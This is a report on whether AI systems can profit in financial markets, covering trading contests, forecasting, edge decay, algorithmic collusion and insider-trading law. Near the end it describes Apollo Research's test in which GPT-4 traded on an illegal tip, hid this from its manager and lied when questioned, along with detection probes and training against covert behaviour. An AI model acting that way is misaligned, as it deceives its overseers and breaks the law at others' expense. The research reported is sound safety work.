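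The models bought the shares with the most positive headlines, but they earned just as much when Wang took the headlines away. Other traders had probably already acted on the headlines, as the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis would predict. Traders notice headlines faster than other news, though, so a long report or an obscure court filing might still have been useful.

### Narrower forecasts

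Language models do better when they only have to answer a question about a company. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models access to financial filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts of company calls and up to ten web searches. For the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time, according to Bloomberg. That was the best result so far, and the firm's founder says new models usually improve on old ones.

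The 68% score isn't evidence of much skill without a comparison. If two-thirds of the estimates moved up that quarter, a program that always answered "up" would have scored almost as well. The score also doesn't show whether share prices already reflected what ChatGPT predicted.

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang, provided the best early evidence that language models could forecast returns. They asked ChatGPT whether headlines published after its training data ended were good or bad for a company's share price. Shares with good scores did better the next day than shares with bad ones, especially among small companies. In a later version of the study, the Sharpe ratio of a simulated strategy fell from about 6.5 in late 2021 to about 1.2 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang thought the decline was consistent with more investors using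 language models, which would also help explain why Wang found no benefit from headlines in 2026.

*The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), by Ed deHaan of Stanford and colleagues, reports a much larger gain. In a simulation covering 1990 to 2020, their AI analyst used public information to adjust the holdings of American mutual funds every quarter. It would have beaten 93% of the funds' managers. The average manager produced about $2.8 million of alpha a quarter, and the AI would have added about $17 million more.

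This AI was a conventional machine-learning program, not a language model. It was competing with people in the 1990s who had nothing like it, and deHaan expected much of the advantage to disappear if every investor had the same tool. The study is strong evidence that fund managers left useful public information unused, but it does not show that the same information would still be worth $17 million a quarter today.

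### Forecasting tournaments

AI has made faster progress at forecasting events such as elections, wars and new laws. Metaculus (2026), which runs a large forecasting website, said in February 2026 that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and would probably stay ahead until mid-2027. But on September 5 an AI became the first to win the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth.

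These were mostly specialised systems, built by startups, that combine several language models and guide them through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, describes the tournament results as "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found in a separate test that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. The Preseen forecaster gives a believable reason for the improvement: an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

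Prediction markets are closer to share trading than tournaments are. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a forecaster has to beat the market price. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the cup, began betting $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi in June and was up 6% by September. One of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months.

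Luck alone could produce the second result. At fair odds, the chance of multiplying your money 55,000 times is at most 1 in 55,000. If a million people had each tried it with $35, as many as 18 might have succeeded without any skill. Kalshi has very many users, and this was the sixth-best return in its history. Still, the winner was building a good forecasting system at the time, so skill is a more likely explanation for him than for a random user.

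Whatever explains the growth, it could not have continued for long. Another seven months at the same rate would have turned $1.94 million into more than $100 billion, which is far more than other people on Kalshi could lose.

There is less evidence that these systems can beat the stock market. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of FutureSearch claims to be beating it by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances purchases against short sales so that market-wide moves roughly cancel out. The author believes him but says it could be luck. If an independent audit confirmed the result over several years, it would be the best for any language-model system in this section.

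### Are the models or the markets to blame?

People who run trading contests mostly blame the way the models trade. Jay Azhang, who founded Nof1, told Bloomberg that language models are good at research but poor at weighing each piece of information. They also buy and sell at the wrong times, bet the wrong amounts and trade too often. Nof1 found that small changes in the wording of a model's instructions could greatly change how often it traded and how much it bet.

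In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 13 models trade ten Chinese shares in simulated accounts from March to June 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, gaining 10.8%, while holding all ten shares would have gained 1.7%. The researchers also checked the reasoning behind the trades, and at 73% of the decision points with trades they found at least one error or a claim that the records could not confirm. For example, a model might justify buying a share by citing the company's growing revenue while ignoring large losses reported in the same document.

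Some models misstated what they owned. Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors of this kind, such as giving the wrong cash balance, at 49% of its trading points. When Liu and colleagues replayed the contest without the trades based on poor evidence, the average return rose by almost 9 percentage points. Four months and ten shares are a small sample, but these trades seem to have been expensive.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) found a similar weakness among hundreds of AI agents that traded cryptocurrency contracts for their users in the summer of 2026. About 43% of their positions gained at least 3% at some point in the first day, yet half of those ended in a loss. A fixed rule for when to sell would have added about 0.4% per position. As a group, the agents lost money and did worse than comparable human customers of the same exchange.

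Better software could probably correct many of these mistakes. Wang found that models reliably follow simple trading rules. Telling one GPT-based agent to keep more cash, for instance, cut its holdings of shares by 30 percentage points. But correcting mistakes only brings a bad trader up to the market's return, and in most of these tests nothing suggests that the models had any information that prices did not already reflect.

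Better models also do not seem to trade better, which suggests that the obstacle is the market rather than the models' general ability. T.J. gave several leading models the same 416 trading situations and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. HKU Business School also found that the models with the best reasoning and coding scores were not necessarily the best traders. Stronger models usually write better programs, and if a lack of general ability explained the trading losses, they should at least have lost less money.

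Special training might help more than general ability. *Alpha-R1* (2025) describes a language model trained to choose among trading signals. Its strategy gained about 41% a year in a backtest on the CSI 300, but the practical limit was about 100 million yuan ($14 million), because larger trades would have moved prices too much. Even if the backtest is right, the strategy would earn only about $5 million a year at that size.

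Another specially built system, *OOM-RL* (2026), reports an alpha of almost 30% a year on the same index. Its developers measured this themselves, using only three rough style measures and no adjustment for industries, so some of the 30% may come from investment style, which a stricter method would have removed.

The label "AI trading system" can also be misleading. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with language-model analysts whose simulated account had been running on fixed backup rules instead of the language models. The account gained 34.5% in less than six months, while a fund following the S&P 500 gained 14.4%, but the account also fell further from its highest point than the fund did.

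Investment firms are cautiously starting to use AI to invest real money. The Insider reports that AI agents choose the shares for a new American fund called AI Clarity, while its human managers set limits and approve the trades. The fund lost 0.3% in October 2026, when the S&P 500 lost almost 1%, but such a small difference over one month is very weak evidence that AI can beat the market.

Newer models may do better. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, but neither model appears to have a published trading record yet. Liu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to check other models' trades, and its judgments matched the human experts' about 92% of the time. Being able to recognise badly reasoned trades might also help a model avoid making them.

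Public contests may also miss the best AI traders. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same models to do better inside a good hedge fund, where they would have private research and cheaper trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. But he warns that when such strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while", because their owners will earn more by keeping them secret.

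## How long would an advantage last once rivals had similar AI?

Once rivals could find the same patterns, a forecasting advantage would probably lose much of its value within months or a few years. The advantage could last longer if its owner had a better AI and kept it secret, or if only a few traders had such AI and avoided competing hard with one another.

### How an edge wears away

Suppose an AI discovers that a share is worth $2 more than its price, and that every million shares bought raises the price by $1. If nobody else knows, its owner does best by buying a million shares. The price then moves halfway to the true value, and the owner makes $1 million. If a rival's AI makes the same discovery, the two traders compete, and each buys about 667,000 shares. They push the price two-thirds of the way and make $444,000 each. More rivals leave even less:

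| Traders with the same forecast | Part of the $2 error that their orders remove | Profit for each trader | Profit for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $444,000 | $889,000 |
| 5 | 83% | $111,000 | $556,000 |
| 10 | 91% | $33,000 | $331,000 |

The discoverer of a trading pattern loses more than half of the profit if it has one equally good rival, and 97% if it has nine. Barucca and Morone quote the economists Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger, who wrote that in an efficient market predictable returns can exist only "locally in time". Once many investors discover a pattern, their trades remove it.

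McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how far this happened to patterns that academics had published. They collected 97 characteristics that 80 studies had found to predict share returns, such as a company's size or its recent returns. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and selling short the fifth predicted to do worst.

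These trades gained an average of 0.582% a month in the years the original studies covered, 0.402% between the end of the data and publication, and 0.264% after publication. Allowing for differences between the predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns were 26% lower between the end of the data and publication than in the original study period, and 58% lower after publication.

The original researchers may have been lucky in their choice of data, which would explain some or all of the first 26%. McLean and Pontiff attributed the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the patterns from the studies. Trading in the affected shares rose after publication, as did short selling of those the studies predicted would do badly. McLean told Fortune (2012) that this trading brings prices closer to what the companies are worth and makes the strategy less profitable.

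The patterns did not disappear in the period after publication, which averaged 13 years. But the remaining gains were larger in shares that are hard to trade, where a large account can earn little. Patterns based only on past prices and trading weakened the most. An AI's rivals could find those easily, because everyone has the data.

An AI's owner would not publish its methods, and secrecy can preserve an edge for a long time, as the Medallion fund showed. But if rivals' AI found the same patterns independently, the edge could shrink as it does after publication. The headline-trading strategy that Lopez-Lira and Tang simulated with ChatGPT weakened much faster than the academic patterns. Its Sharpe ratio fell by about half each year while language models were spreading.

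### What is a better AI worth when others have one?

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market in which all investors can read the same public record of prices, payouts and economic statistics, but some have programs that can process more of it. Each investor also has a private clue about the asset's next payout, such as something learned by visiting a supplier. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random orders keep the price from revealing everything that investors know.

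The benefit of switching from a basic program to an advanced one is:

benefit = ln(V_basic ÷ V_advanced) ÷ 2a

V is the variance that remains in the payout after an investor has used the program, seen the current price and taken the private clue into account. As before, a measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and ln is the natural logarithm. Extra computation is therefore worth only what it reveals beyond the price and the investor's own clue. If those already reveal everything the advanced program would find, the upgrade is worth nothing.

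In the main numerical example, eight hidden factors drive the economy. The basic program reads two current economic indicators, and the advanced one also reads the indicators, prices and payouts from the three previous rounds. When nobody else has the advanced program, V_basic is about 5.7% larger than V_advanced, and the upgrade is worth 0.0233 in the model's units of money. After 55% of investors have upgraded and everyone has retrained, the difference falls to about 2.5% and the value of the upgrade to 0.0102.

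The benefit falls because investors with the advanced program trade on what they find in the old records, and their trades move the price. An investor with the basic program can then infer some of those findings from the price without doing the analysis. In the example, the price gives such an investor about 36% more information than before.

The same price gives about 13% less information to someone who already has the advanced analysis. If an AI can infer a company's sales from published reports, it learns less from a visit to the company's supplier. The AI's owner therefore trades less on the visit, and the price reflects less of that private knowledge. Shimao found a similar effect when two language models received the same invented private estimate of a company's earnings in 50 cases. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecasts about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2.

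### Neural networks and real earnings

Shimao also trained neural networks to trade in a simulated market. The smaller network had 200 adjustable numbers and the larger one 4,260, and both used public data from the previous 16 rounds. One investor group again made up 55% of the market, and 0%, 50% or 100% of that group used the larger network. Shimao ran each case from three starting points, for nine markets in total. The traders retrained six times on prices that their own orders had helped to set.

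Shimao then fixed the traders' behaviour and tested two new investors, one with each network. Both saw the same price and the same private clue, and both were too small to affect the market. The larger network's benefit was 0.0213 when no one in the group used it, 0.0160 when half did and 0.0119 when all did, a fall of 44%. The benefit fell with each of the three starting points.

Shimao used data on American companies to test, outside a simulation, whether market prices can replace some analysis. The data covered 58,807 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter) from 2018 to 2025. Two statistical programs predicted how far a company's next earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. The simpler one used 14 facts about each company, and the more flexible one used 54, including longer histories. Shimao trained both on earlier years only and tested each with and without three current facts: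 the share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return.

The current facts reduced the simple program's squared error by 0.60% and the flexible program's by only 0.14%, a gain that could be due to chance. They closed about 15% of the gap between the two programs, which supports the idea that prices contain some of the results of better analysis. But most of the flexible program's advantage remained, and the test did not compare the market before and after AI traders became common.

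Share price reactions to the eventual earnings announcements fit the same explanation. The extra part of the earnings surprise that the flexible program had predicted moved prices only about 28% as much as the part it had missed. Traders may already have acted on the predictable part. They may also have cared less about it because it was little help in predicting the company's later profits.

### How far can the model market be trusted?

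The numerical example gives better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size. Shimao tried 180 versions of it with different settings. The calculation reached a stable result in 147 of them, and the benefit of upgrading fell in all 147. The other 33 provide no evidence either way.

After twelve rounds of retraining on fresh data, the neural networks' trades were still changing by 4–5% with each round. The benefits also exclude the cost of computing, so an upgrade with a positive benefit could still cost more than it is worth.

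Shimao's mathematics also allows the opposite result. If the spread of AI made basic programs' forecasts worse without harming advanced ones, upgrading would become more valuable, and investors might keep buying better AI in an arms race.

The most important assumption for someone hoping to get rich is that everyone who upgrades gets the same program, so the price can reveal most of what the program would find. An AI that was better than all the others could find patterns that no rival had traded on, which the price would not already reveal. Shimao's figures therefore show that catching up with others pays less than upgrading first, but not how much an AI could earn by staying ahead.

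### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model's developer controls access to it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer gaps on some skills, including six to seven months on cyber tasks and about seven months on questions about photos of furniture assembly.

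These tests do not measure trading, and models with better general scores have not consistently traded better. Still, four months is a reasonable first estimate of how long rivals would take to match the leader's current public model. They might then need more time to connect their AI to their data and trading systems.

Four months is too short to turn a small sum into a fortune. At a gain of 2% a day, $1 million would grow to about $5.3 million over the roughly 84 trading days in that period, and reaching $1 billion would take nearly 17 months. Someone who already had billions could make much more. The forecaster in the earlier example who was right 75% of the time about every American share made about $23 billion a year after closing its positions. At that rate, it could make almost $8 billion in four months.

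The lead could last longer than four months, because the leader would also be improving its AI. If the gap stayed the same, rivals would always be four months behind. The fastest trading firms in Stockholm kept their lead in this way for at least five years. So each pattern might be profitable for only a few months while the company that found it stayed ahead for years.

Rivals may be able to get similar AI without waiting for open models, since developers sell access to closed ones. Hedgeweek's *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic* reports that ExodusPoint, a hedge fund with about $15 billion, is adding Anthropic's Claude to its internal AI platform, which more than 80% of employees use every week. According to Perfil, Anthropic's engineers are helping Millennium, which manages over $92 billion, build an AI risk analyst. Millennium's more than 340 investment teams already use Claude, and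 the firm will test Anthropic's most advanced models more widely.

The partnerships mostly concern research, risk and everyday operations, and neither fund has said that Claude will trade on its own. So far ExodusPoint has reported time savings rather than trading profits. But the partnerships make it harder for any one fund to gain a lasting advantage by using Claude, because its competitors can buy the same model.

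### A model that nobody else can use

A developer could avoid this problem by keeping its best model private. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Comparisons of publicly available models cannot show how far ahead such a model is. If a developer used a model privately for six months before releasing it, and open models took another four months to match it, the developer's lead over open models would be ten months.

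There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used this model to trade, and skill in mathematics does not guarantee an edge in markets. Other developers may have unreleased models too, so OpenAI's lead over them could be much shorter than its lead over the public. A developer that kept a model for trading would also give up the income from selling it.

Trading on a model's conclusions would reveal some of them, even if the model itself stayed secret. Rivals would see the price move, and their own programs could learn from that. Secrecy would therefore protect the ability to find new patterns better than it would protect any one pattern.

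### When similar AIs do not compete

Each investor in Shimao's market is too small to affect the price, but a few large AI traders could affect it and might learn to trade less aggressively. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that AI traders could sustain profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent".

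Dou and colleagues first worked out when collusion was possible in theory, then replaced the model's informed traders with learning programs. Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a set of slides on the study, describes the setting as a repeated version of Kyle's market. The programs use Q-learning. Each program keeps a score for every order size in every situation, usually picks the order with the highest score, and updates that order's score after seeing how much it earned.

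In the example at the start of this section, two competing traders made $444,000 each. If each bought only 500,000 shares, the price would move less and they would make $500,000 each. But either could cheat by buying 750,000 shares, making $562,500 and leaving the other with $375,000.

The two traders can prevent cheating with a price-trigger strategy. They cannot see each other's orders, but they know the price should rise by $1 if both hold back. If it rises by $1.25, they go back to competing for a while. Cheating gains $62,500 once, and each round of competition costs the cheat about $56,000, so two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable. A program can learn this by trial and error if large orders keep leading to lower profits afterwards.

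The strategy works only if traders can detect cheating from the price. If random orders often move the price by a dollar, nobody can tell whether an extra 25 cents came from a cheat. Dou and colleagues found that price triggers work only when there is little random trading and prices are not very efficient. In a highly efficient market, informed traders can profit only by hiding their orders among random ones, which also hides cheating.

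The other mechanism is a shared learning mistake. Large orders may be more profitable on average, but noise makes their results vary more. A program may try a large order a few times, lose money through bad luck and give it a low score. It then stops placing large orders, so it never gets the results that would correct the score. If all the programs learn this way, they trade cautiously and earn more than they would by competing.

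This mechanism needs no threat of punishment, and it can persist even when prices are efficient or noise is high. But it works only if the programs share the same weakness. A trader whose AI learned differently could place larger orders and take some of the others' profits.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that there can be no collusion without a secret agreement. This is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't change the traders' profits. The lack of an agreement could even help them keep the money. An earlier version of the study, quoted by Fair Observer, warned that such profits were possible "even without explicit coordination that violates antitrust regulations".

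The study shows that AI traders can keep making profits when they compete with each other, but not that they do so in real markets. Its programs were much simpler than today's leading AI models and had many rounds to learn in a stable environment, whereas real traders face new rivals and changing conditions.

Collusion also becomes harder as more traders get similar AI. With ten traders in the example, each would make $100,000 by holding back and $33,000 by competing. A trader that cheated while the other nine held back would make about $302,000, and it would take more than three rounds of competition to cancel the extra profit.

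## Could an AI profit from information that others lack?

An AI could profit from information that others lack, even if it were no better than its rivals at analysis. The information could come from public documents that nobody else has read carefully, new data that the AI's owner collects, the owner's plans, or customers' messages to an AI service. Anyone may read public documents or buy data, so rivals can catch up. They can't easily get a company's plans or its customers' messages, but trading on those is often illegal.

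### Reading more and measuring more

Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen showed in *Lazy Prices* (2020) how much a careful reader could learn from public documents. American companies mostly repeat last year's wording in their regular reports. When a company changed its wording a lot, its shares tended to do badly over the following months. A simulated strategy that shorted these shares and bought those of companies that changed little had an alpha of up to 1.88% a month. Prices hardly reacted when the reports came out, so most investors apparently missed the changes.

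But comparing two documents doesn't take much intelligence, and any fund can now have a language model do it. An AI would probably keep an advantage longer if it connected documents that nobody had thought to compare.

New data can be worth more than better analysis of existing data. Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over shops' car parks to see how busy they were. In 2011 a company called RS Metrics began selling similar information from satellite images. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's images of 67,078 shops belonging to 44 large American retailers, from 2011 to 2017.

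The researchers calculated how full each retailer's car parks were compared with a year earlier. They then simulated buying shares in the 25% of retailers with the best figures and selling short the 25% with the worst, for the three days around each earnings announcement. The shares bought did 1.66% better than comparable shares, and those sold short did 3.10% worse. The total gain was 4.76%, or 4.73% after the fees for borrowing shares.

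An investor with $10 million on each side would have made about $1.9 million a year, before trading costs and the price of the data. Access to the images cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and processing them cost more. With $1 million on each side, the gain would have been about $190,000, which might not have paid for the images. A very rich investor would have had few chances to trade, because the 44 companies report only four times a year, and large orders would have moved their prices.

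On average, individual investors lost out by buying shares in retailers with emptier car parks just before the bad news, while short sellers bet against the same companies. At first, share prices were no quicker to reflect what the images showed, but they gradually became quicker as more investors used such data.

Katona and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding by Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang that satellite data let human analysts forecast earnings more accurately than an AI program. So a trader with the right facts may not need the best AI. But an AI could make new facts much cheaper to collect, for example by counting ships in thousands of images or checking a million shop prices every day.

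### Product releases and share prices in 2026

AI developers know their own plans before anyone else does, and in 2026 several of their announcements came shortly before large falls in other companies' share prices.

On Friday, January 30, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its assistant Claude Cowork do specialised work in law, sales, finance and other fields. Shares in software and data companies fell the following Tuesday. According to Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026), Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell a record 16%, and London Stock Exchange Group nearly 13%. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* reports that an index of American software companies lost 4% that day, or more than $285 billion.

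Some headlines reported a much larger loss, such as Nolan's *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026). Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) also puts the loss at about $1 trillion, but counts from January 28. The plug-ins came out two days later, so they can't have caused the whole loss. The software index had also been falling since October, and by February 4 it was 26% below its peak.

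Tech Newsday's *Software shares drop as AI agents rattle investors* (2026) names a second trigger, the rapid spread of OpenClaw. This freely available AI agent could write emails and book travel. Some analysts thought investors had overreacted. Mark Murphy of J.P. Morgan told Reuters it was illogical to conclude from such tools that every company would replace its essential software with software it built itself.

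The plug-ins probably did matter, because some of the worst falls were at companies that sell legal information, a business that one of the plug-ins directly threatened. Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) reports that shares in financial services also fell on February 5, when Anthropic released a version of Claude for financial research. On February 20, Anthropic announced a tool for finding software flaws, and shares in security-software companies then fell.

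Even so, advance knowledge of the plug-ins would have helped a trader less than these falls suggest, because the plug-ins had been public for a full trading day before the big drop. Knowing how investors would react would have been more valuable, but Anthropic's staff had no special source for that.

A developer would also have a lot to lose by trading, because it would risk its customers' trust. If Anthropic had sold short $5 billion of software shares and they had fallen by 4%, it would have made $200 million before costs. That is less than 2% of its preliminary second-quarter revenue, which was more than $11.5 billion according to *Anthropic二季收入超115亿 软件股集体大跌* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

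Share prices also fell when Bloomberg reported Anthropic's revenue figure in August. ServiceNow and Rapid7 each lost 4.5% and monday.com lost 4.9%, apparently because investors took the figure as a sign that customers were moving their spending from ordinary software to AI. The figure is a better example of valuable inside knowledge than the plug-ins, because Anthropic was still private and few outsiders could have known it.

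### The September sell-off

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. The heads of OpenAI and xAI said they agreed. By the end of Monday, a fund of chipmakers' shares had lost 5.3%, while the S&P 500 had lost 0.5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese company that invests heavily in AI, fell by as much as 13.2%.

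Investors had other reasons to sell. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, notes that oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also ruled out taking the company public that year.

On Monday morning Intel and AMD fell 5–6%, while Alphabet rose almost 2% and Meta about 1.4%. The prospect of an AI slowdown explains this split more easily than expensive oil and higher interest rates do. Chipmakers would lose orders, but their biggest customers could stop building data centres and keep the cash, as the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg. The essay was therefore probably the main reason chipmakers did so much worse than the rest of the market, though nobody can say exactly how much of the fall it caused.

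Someone who had read the essay early could have bet against chipmakers, but there is no evidence that anyone did. Protos' *Public company insider sells outweighed buys 10-to-1 in August* reports that technology executives sold a lot of shares in the preceding weeks, including about $411 million by one Nvidia director, and that none of them broke insider-trading rules. Executives regularly sell shares, so sales before a fall are very weak evidence that the sellers expected it.

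Asianet Newsable's *Cathie Wood’s ARK Invest Loads Up $90M In Anthropic Shares* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, so Anthropic's staff now have inside information about a listed company. But people who know a company well can still fail to predict its share price. According to the German report *Anthropic Aktie*, the company's finance chief sold 830,000 shares on November 27 at an average of $90.60, and disclosed the sale to the regulator. Two trading days later, the shares closed at $110.76.

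### The OpenAI dismissal

According to a WIRED report reprinted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, OpenAI told its staff in early 2026 that it had fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The company gave Polymarket as an example of such a market. It has not revealed who the employee was, what the bets were or how much the employee earned.

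Much weaker evidence suggests that other people did the same. Polymarket records every bet publicly, under the address of a digital wallet instead of a name. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider bets on OpenAI, going back to March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, bets totaling $309,486 on the right outcome came from 13 wallets with no trading history. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Altman, someone used another new wallet to bet that he would return as chief executive. The bet made over $16,000 and was the only one ever placed from that wallet.

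Unusual Whales inferred this from the age of the wallets, their history and the size of their bets. The 13 wallets could belong to 13 employees, to one employee, or to outsiders who had heard a rumour. Judging how suspicious they are would also require knowing how many new wallets made similar bets and lost. Nobody has publicly connected any of the flagged wallets to the dismissed employee.

The sums are also small compared with those in share trading. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Chairman Affirms Intent to Pursue Insider Trading Transgressions in Prediction Markets* cites an estimate that suspicious bets on Polymarket, on all subjects, made more than $143 million in the two years to February 2026.

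Some people think such bets are useful because they reveal the truth sooner. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised his market for giving people a financial reason to disclose what they know, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But insiders' profits come from other bettors, who may leave if they expect to keep losing. In March 2026 Polymarket published rules against betting on stolen confidential information or illegal tips (Roberts, 2026, *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*).

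### What customers type

An AI company's customers may give it more valuable secrets than its own staff do. A lawyer might ask a chatbot to check a merger agreement, or an accountant might ask it to summarise a company's unpublished results. Large numbers of ordinary messages could be valuable too. If thousands of people suddenly asked about the same side effect of a drug, the AI company could learn about the problem before the drug's maker announced it.

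There is no public evidence that any AI company trades on its customers' messages. The closest parallel is a case involving Google's search data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading*, US authorities charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with using the company's internal data to bet on its "Year in Search" rankings before they were published. They allege that he placed more than 20 bets with almost perfect accuracy and made about $1.2 million.

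Companies, not just their employees, can misuse such data. In 2021 App Annie, which measured the use of mobile apps, paid about $10 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC said that App Annie had promised app makers it would use their figures only in combined, anonymous form, but had then used individual companies' figures to improve estimates that it sold to investment firms.

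An AI company could make a similar mistake without anyone deciding to trade on secrets. If it trained a forecasting model on customers' messages, the model might absorb confidential facts that its operators never saw.

### What the law forbids

American law does not require everyone in a market to have the same information. The main rule against insider trading, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, forbids deception. Courts generally treat trading on secret information without disclosing it as deception only if the trader broke a duty to someone.

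In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer. He had figured out the names of takeover targets from documents that left them blank, then made about $30,000 by buying the targets' shares. The court held that he owed no duty to the sellers.

Someone in Chiarella's position would probably lose today, because in 1997 the court accepted the misappropriation theory. James O'Hagan, a lawyer, had made more than $4.3 million by trading on a takeover his firm's client was planning. He owed no duty to the target's shareholders, but he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using their information. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* reports that authorities used the same theory in April 2026 against a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation.

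A trader can break the rule by using a secret about one company to trade in another. Matthew Panuwat worked for Medivation, a drug company. In 2016, minutes after learning that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, he bought options on Incyte, a similar company. Incyte's shares rose about 8% when the news came out, and he made about $107,000. A jury found him liable in 2024 in *SEC v. Panuwat*. Medivation's policy had forbidden employees to use its secrets to trade in other listed companies. An AI company's employee who sold a software maker's shares short before the AI company launched a product could be in a similar position.

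The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation is stricter because it does not require a breach of duty. It applies to anyone who trades on inside information and knows, or should know, that it is inside information. The EU's highest court has held that authorities may presume that an insider who trades while holding such information has used it, unless the insider shows otherwise.

These are the usual consequences for each kind of information, though many cases would depend on the details:

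| Information | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Trading is lawful | Trading is lawful |
| Data the owner collects | Lawful if the owner deceived nobody and broke no promise to get it | Lawful if it comes from public observation, but secret data that would move a price may be inside information |
| The owner's own plans | The company can often trade on them, as an inventor can on an invention, but employees usually need its permission | Risky if the plans would move another company's share price |
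| Customers' messages | Usually illegal if the owner promised to keep them confidential | Illegal if they contain inside information |

Both systems let analysts draw conclusions from public facts, even conclusions a company is trying to hide. American lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and it also covers private details that are too minor to matter to investors by themselves. It would protect an AI that combined thousands of public facts.

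The protection does not apply if one of the fragments is itself an important secret. A human analyst can usually say which documents led to a trade, but the owner of an AI that had read both public records and confidential files might be unable to prove that the confidential files made no difference. Keeping those files away from the trading system would be much safer than telling it to ignore them.

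### The simulated tip

An AI might also break the law without its owner wanting it to. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried this with GPT-4 in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023). They told the model that it was managing shares for an investment firm and simulated the rest:

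1. The firm's manager wrote that the company was in trouble and needed much better results. The model then looked for good trades and failed to find any.
2. A trader at the same firm told it about a merger that had not been announced. The message made clear that this was inside information, and the manager had said that trading on such information was forbidden.
3. The model could then trade, and had to report to the manager afterwards.

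GPT-4 bought the shares about three times out of four. When it did, it usually hid the tip from its manager and gave another reason for the trade, such as market trends. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually lied again. Less pressure and clearer prohibitions made the illegal trade less common.

The test shows that a model can break a rule it has just read, but the 75% rate depends on a scenario that the researchers designed to tempt it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo researchers used a version of the scenario with Llama 3.3, a newer open-weight model, which also hid the reason for its trades. A simple detector that they trained on the model's internal activity could usually tell the deceptive reports from the honest ones.

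Training can also make hidden rule-breaking less common. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo taught two models to reason about a set of rules against secret misbehaviour. Across a wide range of tests, one model, o3, acted covertly 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which may have made them behave better than they would in real work. These results also do not show how often the leading models of 2026 would act on a tip if they had real money and access to a company's email.

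### Who is liable when an AI trades?

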